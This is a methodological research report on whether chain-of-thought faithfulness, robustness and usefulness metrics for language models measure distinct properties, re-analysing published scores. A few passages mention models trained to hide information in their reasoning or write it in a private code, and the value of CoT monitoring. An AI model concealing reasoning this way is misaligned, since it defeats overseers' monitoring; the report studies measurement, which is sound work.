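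*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applies three of the 1959 criteria to language models that simulate users with assigned personalities. Across 360 tests, scores for the same personality facet by different methods correlated significantly above zero in 99% of cases. These correlations were higher than those between different facets measured by different methods in 79% of cases, and higher than those between different facets measured by the same method in 71%. Only 68% of the tests met all three criteria. Testing for convergence alone would have passed almost all 360, including nearly a third in which the facets were not clearly distinct.

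Benchmarks rarely measure every property by every method, so Desai and colleagues adapted the approach. They grouped 56 benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, then tested whether benchmarks in the same group ranked models more similarly than benchmarks in different groups. They also tested whether one underlying ability predicted a model's answers on two benchmarks as well as two separate abilities did. BBQ-accuracy, a social bias benchmark, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. In some cases, benchmarks with a similar design agreed more closely than benchmarks of the same concept, as expected from method variance.

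### What each answer predicts

If the scores are reliable, the competing answers about whether faithfulness, robustness and usefulness are distinct predict different matrices. The shared-artifact explanation needs two rows because accuracy could affect every score, while a bias such as a judge's halo effect would affect only the scores from one method.

| Answer | Same property, different methods | Different properties, same method | Different properties, different methods | After adjusting for accuracy |
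|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three distinct properties | High | Lower | Lowest | Same-property correlations remain |
| One artifact: accuracy | High | High | About equally high | All correlations fall towards zero |
| One artifact: a method bias | Low | High | Low | Same-method correlations remain |
| More than three properties | Often low | Varies | Varies | Low agreement remains |

Real data may well fall between the rows. For example, accuracy could raise every correlation by 0.3 and still leave the validity values highest. That would support the view that the three properties are distinct, but a developer would have to subtract the effect of accuracy before deciding how much each had improved.

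The prediction for more than three properties is the easiest to confuse with poor measurement, since bad tests of a single property also disagree. Testing it requires a larger matrix, with a separate entry for each narrower property. Disclosure of a hint might be measured by a judge's verdict and by a search for words related to the hint. Sensitivity to a false step might be measured by counting changed answers and by checking whether later steps use the false claim. If measures of the same narrower property agree but measures of different ones do not, faithfulness comprises several properties. If even measures of the same narrower property disagree, the tests are at fault and the number of properties remains unknown.

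## What the tests share before any data are collected

The scoring rules alone will produce a correlation between two chain-of-thought scores if both count the same changed answers, or if one treats a changed answer as good and the other treats it as bad. Researchers can estimate the size of this correlation before collecting data, and then avoid mistaking it for a finding about reasoning.

### One test, two names

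Yeo and colleagues use paraphrasing to test robustness. They concede that it also relates to faithfulness, because the same model should reach the same conclusion from similar reasoning, but they keep the robustness label "for the sake of differentiation".

Lanham and colleagues introduced rewording the CoT as a test of faithfulness, since information hidden in the wording would make a CoT unfaithful. The model that did the rewording never saw the question, so it had no incentive to steer the CoT towards the right answer. It reworded only the beginning, because the end of a CoT usually states the answer. Later researchers still call this a test of faithfulness, but they check whether the model's answer changes instead of measuring accuracy. Sun and colleagues expect a faithful CoT to lead to the same answer after rewording, and *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026)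 describes the test in the same way.

Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, score it in the opposite direction. Their paraphrases changed the answer twice as often as their one-word mistakes did, so they concluded that the paraphrases were altering the reasoning and counted a changed answer as faithful. A model that keeps its answer after a paraphrase is therefore robust according to Yeo and colleagues, faithful according to Sun and colleagues, and unfaithful according to Resck and colleagues.

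Such labels can lead to two mistakes, which psychologists call the jingle and jangle fallacies. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, such as treating the mistake test and the paraphrasing test as interchangeable because both are labeled "faithfulness". The jangle fallacy is assuming that two things differ because their names do, such as treating two paraphrasing scores as separate findings because one is called robustness and the other faithfulness.

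Researchers sometimes confuse the jingle and jangle fallacies. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) reviews 17 papers that use numerical representations of text to measure social concepts. It warns about results that accumulate under one label although the underlying variables are not comparable. It calls this the jangle fallacy, but it is the jingle fallacy. Only one of the 17 papers had full evidence of convergent validity, which would expose a jingle, and none had full evidence of discriminant validity, which would expose a jangle.

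A shared test can produce a substantial correlation. Suppose a researcher averages four tests into a faithfulness score, includes paraphrasing among them, and then uses the same paraphrasing score to measure robustness. Even if the four tests are unrelated and vary equally, the two scores will correlate at

$$\frac{1/4}{\sqrt{1/4}} = 0.50.$$

Measures with different formulas can also be nearly equivalent. Resck and colleagues measure how far an edit lowers the probability of the model's original answer and the logarithm of that probability. The two measures rank CoTs almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 1.00. But the median probability before the edit was 1.00, and when the probability falls from 1 to $z'$, the two drops are $1 - z'$ and $-\log z'$, which always put CoTs in the same order. The agreement suggests that the choice of formula matters little, but it is not evidence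 that either formula measures faithfulness.

### A readiness to change answers

The mistake test and the paraphrasing test use different edits, but the results of both depend on how readily a model changes its answers. The following model of that dependence is original to this report.

Let $g$ be the share of answers that a model changes after any edit to its CoT, even one that preserves meaning. Let $d$ be the additional share that it changes when the edit alters the meaning. If a higher score is better on both tests, then

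$$\text{mistake score} = g + d, \qquad \text{paraphrase score} = 1 - g.$$

Here are two invented language models:

| | $g$ | $d$ | Mistake score | Paraphrase score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Model B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Models A and B are equally sensitive to a change of meaning, but Model B changes its answers more readily, which makes it look more faithful and less robust than Model A.

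Across many models, the covariance between the scores is $-\text{var}(g) - \text{cov}(g, d)$. If $g$ and $d$ are independent, the second term is zero, and the correlation is

$$r = -\frac{\text{sd}(g)}{\sqrt{\text{var}(g) + \text{var}(d)}}.$$

With equal variances, the correlation is $-1/\sqrt{2}$, or −0.71. If $g$ has twice the standard deviation of $d$, it is −0.89, and if $g$ has half, it is −0.45. These scoring rules therefore produce a strong negative correlation between "faithfulness" and "robustness" when sensitivity to meaning is unrelated to general readiness to change. Real scores can show the same pattern. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) tested 11 models in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, and on three tasks the two scores correlate at −0.71 to −0.89. A readiness to change answers could also help explain why Sun and colleagues found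 that improving the mistake score in training often made the paraphrasing score worse.

The same readiness makes scores on other tests correlate. Suppose the filler test has a score of $g + f$, where $f$ is a model's additional sensitivity to losing its CoT. If $g$, $d$ and $f$ are independent and have equal variance, the mistake and filler scores correlate at 0.50. A researcher could easily take this as evidence of convergent validity, although the scores share only $g$. Student-model tests of usefulness avoid this problem because the original model doesn't have to answer again with an edited CoT. A weak correlation between usefulness and the other scores might therefore reflect this difference in method.

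There is some evidence that $g$ is above zero. *perturber* (2026), which presents a tool for making meaning-preserving edits, reports cases where harmless-looking changes to a science question turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The answer options stayed identical, and a separate language model had judged the two versions of the question equivalent. This evidence is only indirect, because the edits were to the question and not to a CoT. More direct evidence comes from Yeo and colleagues, who found that a method in which the model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own output did well on the mistake test. They attribute this to a greater tendency to change its answers.

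Accuracy is a poor guide to $g$. If rewording turns 10 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same although 20 answers have changed. Lanham and colleagues found that accuracy was stable after paraphrasing, but this doesn't show how many answers changed.

### Removing that readiness from the score

Subtracting the paraphrase change rate from the mistake change rate recovers the sensitivity to meaning:

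$$(g + d) - g = d.$$

The result is 0.40 for both Model A and Model B. The method works whether or not $g$ and $d$ are independent. Doctors face a similar problem with a diagnostic test that comes back positive for most people. A common way to summarize such a test is to subtract the rate of false alarms from the rate of correct detections.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about language models that grade text. A judge that always gives the same verdict is perfectly stable under harmless edits but misses every important one, while a judge that changes its verdict after any edit catches every important edit but also reacts to every harmless one. Both judges are useless, yet averaging stability and sensitivity gives each a score of 0.5. Chen and colleagues therefore refuse to interpret sensitivity without also measuring stability,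 and they object to combining the two into one number.

The difference $d$ does better than the average here, since both useless judges score 0. But it still loses information, because a model that keeps 90% of its answers after paraphrases and changes 50% after mistakes has the same $d$ as a model that keeps 50% and changes 90%. It would be best to publish both change rates with $d$.

The subtraction relies on several assumptions, and the one most likely to fail is that $g$ is the same for both kinds of edit. Resck and colleagues replaced one word with its antonym to introduce a mistake, but reworded three quarters of the CoT to make a paraphrase. Their paraphrases changed more answers than their mistakes did, so the subtraction would give a negative $d$, but a sensitivity to meaning can't be negative. $d$ would also be negative for 7 of Parcalabescu and Frank's 11 models on one dataset.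 Matching the edits for length and position would make the assumption more plausible.

The effects may also not be additive. A model with a $g$ of 0.80 can have a $d$ of at most 0.20. If a mistake can only change answers that an ordinary edit would have left unchanged, the fairer measure is $d/(1-g)$. This is 0.44 for Model A and 0.57 for Model B, so they no longer tie.

The results also depend on the quality of the edits. Lanham and colleagues judged that their procedure produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, but even a plausible mistake may be irrelevant to the answer. If the CoT about the elephant gives the wrong weight for a goat, a model that follows its reasoning closely should still choose the elephant. Selecting edits by their results inflates $d$. Yeo and colleagues describe keeping a paraphrase only when the answer stays the same and a mistake only when the answer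 changes, which lowers the paraphrase change rate and raises the mistake change rate.

Some of $g$ may also be random variation. In many versions of these tests, the model regenerates the rest of the CoT after the edit, and it might have reached a different answer even without the edit. A control that regenerates the same part of the CoT with no edit would show how much. The difference $d$ is also noisier than either rate. With 100 separate questions for each test, Model A's $d$ of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.29 to 0.51. Any error in the paraphrase rate affects both $d$ and the robustness score, so a researcher who wants to correlate the two should estimate them from different questions.

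### Mentioning everything

Tests that check whether an explanation mentions an influence have a similar weakness. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, point out that a model could pass the counterfactual test every time by repeating the whole question in its explanation. The explanation would always mention the inserted word, but the reader would not learn whether that word affected the answer.

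They therefore insert many words, including ones with little effect, and measure how far each insertion shifts the probabilities of the possible answers. Their score is the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the word. A model that mentions every inserted word, or mentions words at random, gets no credit.

This changed which explanations looked best. When the largest Llama 2 model answered first and explained afterwards, its explanations omitted the influential word in 24.1% of cases on a set of commonsense questions and 29.3% on a set of sentence pairs. The commonsense explanations seem slightly more faithful by omission rate but much less faithful by correlation, which was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the sentence pairs. Their correlation was low because they tended to repeat large parts of the question whether or not those parts mattered.

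### Distinct in principle

It is easy to construct cases in which one property is present and another is missing. Here are three for the elephant question:

| Case | How the model chooses B | Its CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful but useless | It retrieves a stored fact about elephants | "I recall that the elephant is the heaviest, so B" |
| Useful but unfaithful | It follows a professor's hint | The correct weights of all four animals |
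| Robust but unfaithful | It always chooses the second option | A comparison of weights, which it then ignores |

In the faithful case, a student model could copy the answer but would learn nothing that helps it compare other animals. In the useful case, the student could learn the animals' weights, although the original model didn't use them to choose its answer. In the robust case, rewording the CoT won't change the answer, because the model doesn't use the CoT.

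A CoT can also be useless to people even when the model depends on it completely. Siegel and colleagues note that a model might use words in ways that people don't, by accident or because training rewarded it for hiding information. They distinguish causal faithfulness, which requires the answer to depend on the written reasoning, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires only that the text reflect how the model decided. Reasoning written in a private code could be causally faithful without explaining anything to a reader.

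Such examples show that the concepts are distinct, but not that the metrics can tell them apart. The model that always chooses the second option would get a perfect paraphrasing score, and Sun and colleagues would count that score towards faithfulness, so the test would not distinguish robustness from faithfulness in this case.

The examples might also be rare. The lengths of a person's left and right legs are distinct properties, and someone's legs could differ greatly, but a tailor learns little more from measuring both than from measuring one. Chen and colleagues prove that a judge can have any combination of stability and sensitivity. Their proof is compatible with a correlation of −0.71 across the judges or models that people actually build, because it doesn't show how common each combination is.

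### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of the existing tests measures faithfulness. Editing text and comparing the outputs shows only whether the model's responses are consistent with each other, not how the model produced them. The model might produce its answers and explanations through separate internal pathways whose outputs happen to agree. They therefore call these tests of self-consistency, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They say the same of their own measure, which compares how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation.

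Faithfulness and robustness tests might measure the same property. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) come close to this view in *Position*, where they write both as the same kind of rule, in which a relation between inputs requires a matching relation between outputs. For robustness, two prompts with the same meaning should get equivalent answers. For CoT faithfulness, changing a factor that the CoT presents as decisive should change the answer accordingly.

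Pres and colleagues also fit factual consistency and the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy into this framework. Because the framework is so general, the fact that two properties both fit it is weak evidence that they are the same property. A model that never changed its answer would satisfy the robustness rule perfectly but break the faithfulness rule whenever its chain of thought named a decisive factor.

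Siegel and colleagues defend the name "faithfulness". They argue that if changing part of the input changes the model's output, this shows that the model's reasoning process depends on that part of the input in that context. Researchers can then check whether the explanation reflects this dependence. Siegel and colleagues add that looking inside a model does not guarantee a better test. One method was designed to detect from a model's internal activations whether the model represented a statement as true, but later researchers found that it often picked up unrelated features.

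This reply is convincing when an edit changes the answer, since that shows that the answer depends on the CoT, but less so when the answer stays the same. An unchanged answer after a paraphrase is just as consistent with a model that ignores its CoT as with one that follows its meaning. The claim that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness also seems too strong, at least for the mistake test, since a CoT can be accurate even if the model didn't need it.

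### Matching the test to the claim

The choice of name matters less if researchers begin with the claim they want to support. Chen and colleagues draw on a view in measurement theory that validity belongs to a particular interpretation of a score, and not to the test itself. For CoT, different claims call for different evidence:

| Claim | Test | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| The wording hides no information that improves answers | Paraphrasing | Accuracy stays the same |
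| The answer depends on the meaning of the steps | Mistakes and paraphrases of similar size | Mistakes change many more answers |
| The CoT discloses outside influences | Hints with and without an effect | The CoT mentions mainly the hints that mattered |
| The CoT helps people predict the model | Predictions with and without the CoT | Predictions improve |

"Shorter CoTs are more faithful" could be true for one of these claims and false for another. For example, models that write shorter CoTs might disclose hints more often but also encode more hidden information per word.

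The main result of Resck and colleagues illustrates the difference. On questions that test knowledge, a one-word mistake in the CoT affected the probability of 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba, a language with far less text for models to learn from. Resck and colleagues infer that models rely on their reasoning more often when they can't recall the answer. Part of the increase could also occur because models change their answers more easily in Yoruba, whatever the task. The paraphrases Resck and colleagues tested altered the reasoning too much to serve as a control for this. The share of affected answers also rose on mathematics and logic questions, which fits this explanation, but only about half as steeply. General instability wouldn't explain the steeper rise on knowledge questions, so that difference is better evidence for their hypothesis than the increase from 4% to 35%.

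They also suggest that monitoring a model's CoT may be most informative in languages like Yoruba. That claim needs a different test, because a model can rely on its CoT even when the CoT leaves out something that influenced the model. They cite a study in which CoTs in several languages almost never mentioned a misleading hint.

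## A re-analysis of a study that scored all three

Yeo and colleagues scored one model's chains of thought for faithfulness, robustness and usefulness, so their results fill part of a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The model was the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 (70B), which Meta released in 2023. Its scores are weak evidence about current models, but researchers still use the same kinds of test, and the study's difficulties would recur with any model.

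### Choosing an explanation

Yeo and colleagues compared five prompting methods on three commonsense question sets: OpenBookQA, QASC and StrategyQA. One was plain CoT. In question decomposition, the model splits the question into smaller ones and answers those. In Self-Refine, it criticises and rewrites its own output. Self-consistency samples ten CoTs, takes the most common answer, and presents the most probable of the CoTs that led to it.

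The fifth method, SEA-CoT (self-entailment-alignment CoT), was their own. It also samples ten CoTs and takes a majority vote, but it chooses which CoT to present by adding two scores. One is the model's own estimate of the probability that an entailment holds between the CoT and the question with its answer, which roughly means that one text follows from the other. The other is word overlap. If $e$ is the set of words in the CoT and $c$ the set of words in the question and answer, leaving out common words such as "the", then

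$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|e \cap c|}{|e \cup c|}.$$

For the elephant question without its options, $c$ contains "heaviest" and "elephant". The CoT "An adult elephant outweighs a horse" and $c$ have five distinct words between them and share one, so the CoT scores 0.20. "The elephant is the heaviest" gets the maximum score of 1, although it gives no reason.

Wang and colleagues point out that methods of this kind act only after the model has written its CoTs, and don't change how it produces answers. SEA-CoT might find a better description of the model's reasoning, but it can't make the model rely on that reasoning more. The answer also comes from a vote among ten CoTs, so the CoT that SEA-CoT presents is at most part of what produced the answer.

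### The four scores

Yeo and colleagues measured robustness with paraphrasing, and faithfulness with the mistake test and a variant of the counterfactual test. In this variant, GPT-4 edited the question as little as possible so that a different option became correct. For example, a question about what would supplement a squirrel's caloric needs (nuts) became one about a bear's (fish). The new CoT failed if it shared no words with the edited part of the question, so a CoT that mentioned the bear would pass.

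For usefulness, they trained a small student model on the CoTs and computed leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS). They graded the student against the correct answer, not Llama's, so the score mainly measures how well the CoTs help the student learn the task.

The name "usefulness" is open to dispute. *PINTO* (2022), which describes an earlier system for reasoning with model-written explanations, uses LAS to evaluate faithfulness. Yeo and colleagues took their data from that project but called the same metric "usefulness".

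### Nine configurations

The study's three tables of exact scores are all for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning. They compare ways of choosing a CoT, model sizes, and numbers of sampled CoTs. SEA-CoT with the 70B model and ten samples appears in all three, which leaves nine distinct configurations. The paper reports paraphrasing and counterfactual results as failure rates. Here they are subtracted from 100 so that a higher score is better in every column.

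| Configuration | Robustness (paraphrase) | Faithfulness (counterfactual) | Faithfulness (mistake) | Usefulness (LAS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, random choice | 93.90 | 93.56 | 62.17 | 11.87 |
| 70B, most probable CoT | 98.20 | 93.40 | 61.80 | 12.59 |
| 70B, overlap only | 98.44 | 94.96 | 70.83 | 14.88 |
| 70B, entailment only | 97.62 | 94.54 | 69.99 | 13.46 |
| 70B, SEA-CoT | 98.80 | 96.19 | 61.24 | 16.97 |
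| 13B, SEA-CoT | 95.90 | 95.62 | 69.62 | 6.16 |
| 7B, SEA-CoT | 96.21 | 92.19 | 70.62 | 15.97 |
| 70B, SEA-CoT, 30 samples | 97.99 | 94.02 | 67.77 | 17.20 |
| 70B, SEA-CoT, 50 samples | 98.20 | 93.51 | 68.40 | 18.70 |

Yeo and colleagues did not correlate these scores. The correlations below, and all intervals and averages in the rest of this section, are this report's calculations. The "five rows" are the first five, which differ only in how the 70B model's CoT was chosen.

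| Pair of scores | Property | Method | Five rows | Nine rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual and mistake | Same | Different | **0.12** | **−0.12** |
| Mistake and paraphrase | Different | Same | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Counterfactual and paraphrase | Different | Different | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Counterfactual and usefulness | Different | Different | 0.97 | −0.27 |
| Mistake and usefulness | Different | Different | 0.05 | −0.02 |
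| Paraphrase and usefulness | Different | Different | 0.70 | 0.55 |

### Reading the two matrices

Only faithfulness was measured by two methods, so each matrix has one validity value, shown in bold. The matrices contain no reliabilities. The pattern of relations among the properties can't be compared across methods, because robustness and usefulness were each measured by only one.

The five rows fail Campbell and Fiske's other three criteria. The validity value of 0.12 is not significantly above zero. It is lower than the counterfactual test's correlations with usefulness (0.97) and robustness (0.58), which were measured by different methods. It is also lower than the correlation of 0.24 between the mistake and paraphrasing tests, which both count changed answers. At face value, the counterfactual test measures almost the same thing as the student model's improvement and is only weakly related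 to the other test of faithfulness.

That reading depends on how the measures are labelled. Someone who followed *PINTO* in calling LAS a measure of faithfulness would see the 0.97 as excellent convergent validity rather than as a failure.

The nine rows also fail, but for different reasons. The validity value is now slightly negative, and the near-perfect correlation between the counterfactual test and usefulness disappears. The largest remaining correlation is 0.55, between paraphrasing and usefulness, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.89. Using all nine rows instead of only the five could change a researcher's conclusion from two of the scores being redundant to hardly any of them being related.

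### Why neither matrix settles the question

With five rows, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.12 runs from −0.85 to 0.91, so the two faithfulness tests could have a strong positive correlation, a strong negative one or none.

The result depends heavily on one row. Without SEA-CoT, the correlation between the two faithfulness tests rises from 0.12 to 0.99. That is higher than either test's correlation with usefulness (0.92 and 0.89) or robustness (0.49 and 0.52), so the matrix meets the criteria it failed with all five rows. Four rows are too few to make this result reliable, and the five-row result is not much more reliable.

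The 0.97 is probably less solid than its interval of 0.66 to 1.00 makes it look. The formula for the interval assumes independent observations, but these rows all come from one model answering the same questions, and the five selection rules will often have chosen the same CoT. The 0.97 is also the largest of six correlations, and the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

Adding new rows also weakens the correlation. Adding the 13B model's row alone to the first five reduces it to 0.09. That model has an unusually low usefulness score, which Yeo and colleagues found surprising, but this does not fully explain why the correlation weakens. Adding only the two rows with more samples, which use the same 70B model, reduces it to 0.27. With every row except the 13B model's, it is 0.13.

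The nine rows also mix three kinds of change. Changing the selection rule from the most probable CoT to SEA-CoT raises both usefulness and the counterfactual score. Increasing the number of samples from 10 to 50 raises usefulness from 16.97 to 18.70 but lowers the counterfactual score from 96.19 to 93.51. A pooled correlation averages these opposite relations, so it doesn't describe either one.

Noise may also account for some of the differences. The counterfactual scores span only four percentage points. If a test used 500 questions, a failure rate of 5% would have a standard error of about one percentage point, so several of these configurations could easily rank differently in a second run.

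### Words in common

The data can't show that the counterfactual test and the student model measure the same property. Even if their results agreed, repeated words could explain the agreement. SEA-CoT selects CoTs that repeat words from the question and answer, and the counterfactual test passes CoTs that repeat words from the edited part of the question, so SEA-CoT selects for something close to what the test checks.

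Repeated words may also help the student. Yeo and colleagues illustrate SEA-CoT's advantage with a question involving Amish cousins. SEA-CoT chose a CoT containing the word "shunned", whereas other methods' CoTs used "would not wear", which had no direct connection to the question and led to the wrong answer. They take this as evidence that CoTs aligned with the context are easier to learn from. They may be right, but a small student model could also benefit from matching words without following the reasoning. Either way, repeating words from the question could raise both scores.

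Shared words are a plausible influence on the counterfactual score, but they don't fully explain it. Selecting on overlap alone gave a score of 94.96, compared with 93.40 for selecting the most probable CoT. But selecting on entailment alone, which doesn't count words, gave 94.54. The score also fell with a larger pool of candidates, even though the best of 50 CoTs will usually overlap more than the best of 10. Yeo and colleagues suggest that a larger pool makes it harder to optimise every quality at once.

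Other work also shows the weakness of counting words. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) tested 75 models under various prompts. Scores on the original counterfactual test explained only 9% of the variance in scores on the correlational version, which gives no credit for repeating the whole question. Word counts also miss paraphrases. Siegel and colleagues had earlier acknowledged that even their correlational test could misjudge an explanation that used a synonym, and would not penalise an illogical one that mentioned the right words.

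Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, who developed SEA-CoT with a fourth researcher, later criticised the original counterfactual test in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024). They object that the test counts an explanation as faithful by default when an inserted word doesn't change the model's answer, although the unchanged answer reflects the model's robustness. For models trained to follow instructions, the answer stayed the same on 10% to 70% of the questions.

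*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes the same effect in a score of the form

$$1 - \frac{\text{changed answers with no mention of the edit}}{\text{all questions}}.$$

Suppose that edits change 100 answers out of 1,000, and that the explanations mention the edit in 50 of those cases. The score is 0.95, although half of the explanations for the changed answers leave out the edit that caused the change. If the edits had changed 200 answers and the explanations had mentioned the edit in 100 of those cases, the score would have been 0.90, so a model that changes its answers less often looks more faithful.

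This may also have affected the SEA-CoT study, which counts a CoT as unfaithful only if the model answers both the original and the edited question correctly. If the other questions stay in the denominator, a configuration could get a high faithfulness score partly because the model often got one of the two questions wrong.

### Screened edits and accuracy

The mistake and paraphrasing scores have a different problem because Yeo and colleagues screened the edits by their effect on the answer. They did this to catch faulty edits, such as a paraphrase that altered the meaning, but a thorough screen of this kind would discard every failure and give every configuration 100 on both tests.

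The actual scores are 94 to 99 for paraphrasing and 61 to 71 for mistakes, so the screen cannot have been complete. In discussing its limitations, the paper describes asking the model that made the edits, GPT-3.5, to check the outcome, and its prediction would often have differed from what Llama did. Even an incomplete screen narrows the differences between configurations. All but one of the paraphrasing scores lie within three points of each other, and a narrow range tends to weaken correlations.

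Accuracy may also have affected scores on the mistake test. Self-Refine had a high mistake score, which may reflect a tendency to change answers, but it also had weak accuracy. SEA-CoT had the highest accuracy and did worse on the mistake test, which Yeo and colleagues describe as a trade-off. The three model sizes fit the same pattern, since the 70B model had the lowest mistake score. If accuracy does affect the test in this way, a high faithfulness score is partly a sign of a weaker model.

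Accuracy can't easily explain the differences among the five selection rules, though. All five select a CoT that supports the majority answer from the same 70B model, so their accuracy should be about the same. Yet selecting on overlap alone or entailment alone gave mistake scores of about 70, while SEA-CoT, which adds the two criteria, scored 61.

One possible reason is that the mistakes differed between prompting methods. The study's published code generates mistakes and paraphrases separately for each method, but uses the same counterfactual questions for all of them. Different CoTs need different mistakes, and some mistakes matter more to the answer than others. A researcher could check this by having people rate how relevant each mistake was, or by inserting several mistakes into each CoT and averaging the results.

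### What the average score means

Yeo and colleagues compared the five prompting methods by rescaling each of the four scores to between 0 and 1 and averaging them. SEA-CoT had the highest average, and on OpenBookQA it beat most of the other methods by more than 75%.

A researcher could rescale the scores in at least two ways, by dividing each percentage by 100 or by giving the worst method 0 and the best method 1, with the others in between. This table applies both rescalings to the five selection rules. The last column averages the two faithfulness scores first, so that each property has equal weight.

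| Selection rule | Divided by 100 | Worst = 0, best = 1 | Worst = 0, best = 1, properties weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.654 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Most probable CoT | 0.665 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Overlap only | **0.698** | **0.77** | 0.77 |
| Entailment only | 0.689 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| SEA-CoT | 0.683 | 0.75 | **0.83** |

SEA-CoT comes first only in the last column. If all four scores count equally, selecting on overlap alone does better than SEA-CoT under both kinds of rescaling. The size of SEA-CoT's improvement over choosing the most probable CoT depends even more on the rescaling. In the same experiments, its average is 2.7% higher when the scores are divided by 100 and nearly 180% higher when the worst score becomes 0, so a percentage improvement in the average has no fixed meaning.

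Each kind of rescaling also weights the tests in a way nobody chose. Dividing by 100 gives the most influence to the scores that vary most, and mistake scores vary by almost ten points among these rules. Setting the worst score to 0 and the best to 1 gives a range of less than three points on the counterfactual test the same weight as the range of almost ten points in mistake scores.

An average makes sense if all the scores measure one property, because their errors then partly cancel out. There is little reason to think they do here, since SEA-CoT ranks first of the five rules on one of the two faithfulness tests and last on the other. If the scores measure different properties, an average can still make sense for someone who has to make a decision and knows how much each property matters. A developer who wants CoTs for training a smaller model might put nearly all the weight on usefulness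 and sample 50 CoTs per question despite the extra cost. A hospital that wants doctors to check a model's reasoning would need different weights, and equal weights would suit neither the developer nor the hospital.

### The case for several scores

The problems with the average do not undermine the study's argument for measuring more than one quality. Earlier work on CoT explanations had focused on faithfulness, but Yeo and colleagues argued that an explanation serves several goals: a faithful one lets people identify a model's biases, a robust one gives them confidence that the model will cope with noise, and a useful one is something a person or another model can learn from.

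Their results are a good reason to report the scores separately. If they had run only the mistake test, SEA-CoT would have looked like the worst of the five selection rules, even though it had the highest usefulness score. In their experiment with larger samples, usefulness rose while the counterfactual and paraphrasing scores fell slightly. They concluded that one explanation may be more faithful than another but less useful for teaching a weaker model.

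This result is weaker evidence that there are exactly three properties. The larger samples also raised the mistake score from 61.24 to 68.40 while lowering the counterfactual score, although both scores are tests of faithfulness. Usefulness and the counterfactual score moved in opposite directions too. If that shows that usefulness and faithfulness are distinct, the same reasoning implies that the two faithfulness tests measure distinct properties.

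## Correlations and common factors across models and benchmarks

If accuracy explains the scores for faithfulness, robustness and usefulness, more accurate models should score higher on all three. A study of one model can't test this well. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026) compares seven models, from Qwen2.5-1.5B to commercial models such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Its framework, RQEval, can test the prediction only for robustness, because it doesn't measure causal faithfulness (whether the answer depends on the CoT) or usefulness to a reader or a student model.

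### Seven models and six scores

The models answered 975 questions from four sets: school arithmetic (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA), and a synthetic set that Şenol and colleagues wrote. RQEval gives a model six scores on each set.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Share of final answers that are right |
| Consistency | How often the answers agree when the model answers the same question three times |
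| Robustness | Share of correct answers that stay correct when the question is reworded |
| Local coherence | How rarely neighbouring steps of the CoT contradict each other, as judged by a small language model |
| Efficiency | Correctness combined with how short the response is compared with the model's other responses |
| Stability | How similar the text of the CoT is across three runs |

Seven models and four question sets make 28 observations. These are the correlations among the six scores:

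| | Correctness | Consistency | Robustness | Coherence | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.928 | | | | |
| Robustness | 0.627 | 0.634 | | | |
| Coherence | −0.083 | −0.054 | −0.229 | | |
| Efficiency | 0.917 | 0.874 | 0.566 | 0.001 | |
| Stability | 0.573 | 0.458 | 0.637 | −0.262 | 0.548 |

Consistency, robustness and stability all describe a model whose responses stay the same when someone rewords the question or the model answers it again. They correlate with one another at 0.58 on average, but with correctness at 0.71. This is a poor result by Campbell and Fiske's standard, which requires measures of related properties to correlate more with each other than with measures of something else.

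Local coherence is the exception, as it does not correlate significantly with any other score. Şenol and colleagues take this as evidence that it carries information that correctness does not. That may be right, but a very noisy score would also show no significant correlations, and they report no reliability estimate for coherence. A one-sentence response also gets a perfect coherence score, because it has no neighbouring steps that could contradict each other. Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, scored 0.974 for coherence on StrategyQA while answering only 52% of the questions correctly. Short responses could produce such a result without any careful reasoning.

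### Links built into the definitions

Some of these correlations follow from the formulas. For each question, efficiency is the harmonic mean of correctness (1 or 0) and a brevity score, which runs from 0 for the model's longest response to 1 for its shortest. A wrong answer scores 0 however short it is, and a right answer with a brevity score of 0.5 scores 0.67. If every right answer had that brevity score, each model's efficiency would be 0.67 times its correctness, and the two scores would correlate perfectly. The observed correlation of 0.917 is therefore weak evidence that accurate models are also concise.

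Şenol and colleagues also call the link between correctness and robustness structural, because only correct answers count towards robustness. However, the two don't have to correlate under this definition. A model that gets 40% of the questions right could still answer all of those correctly after rewording, and so could a model that gets 90% right.

Guessing is a more likely source of the link. Suppose a model knows the answers to some four-option questions, guesses the rest at random, and pays no attention to wording. Its lucky guesses will usually not survive a second attempt. The expected scores are:

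| Share of answers known | Correctness | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 80% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

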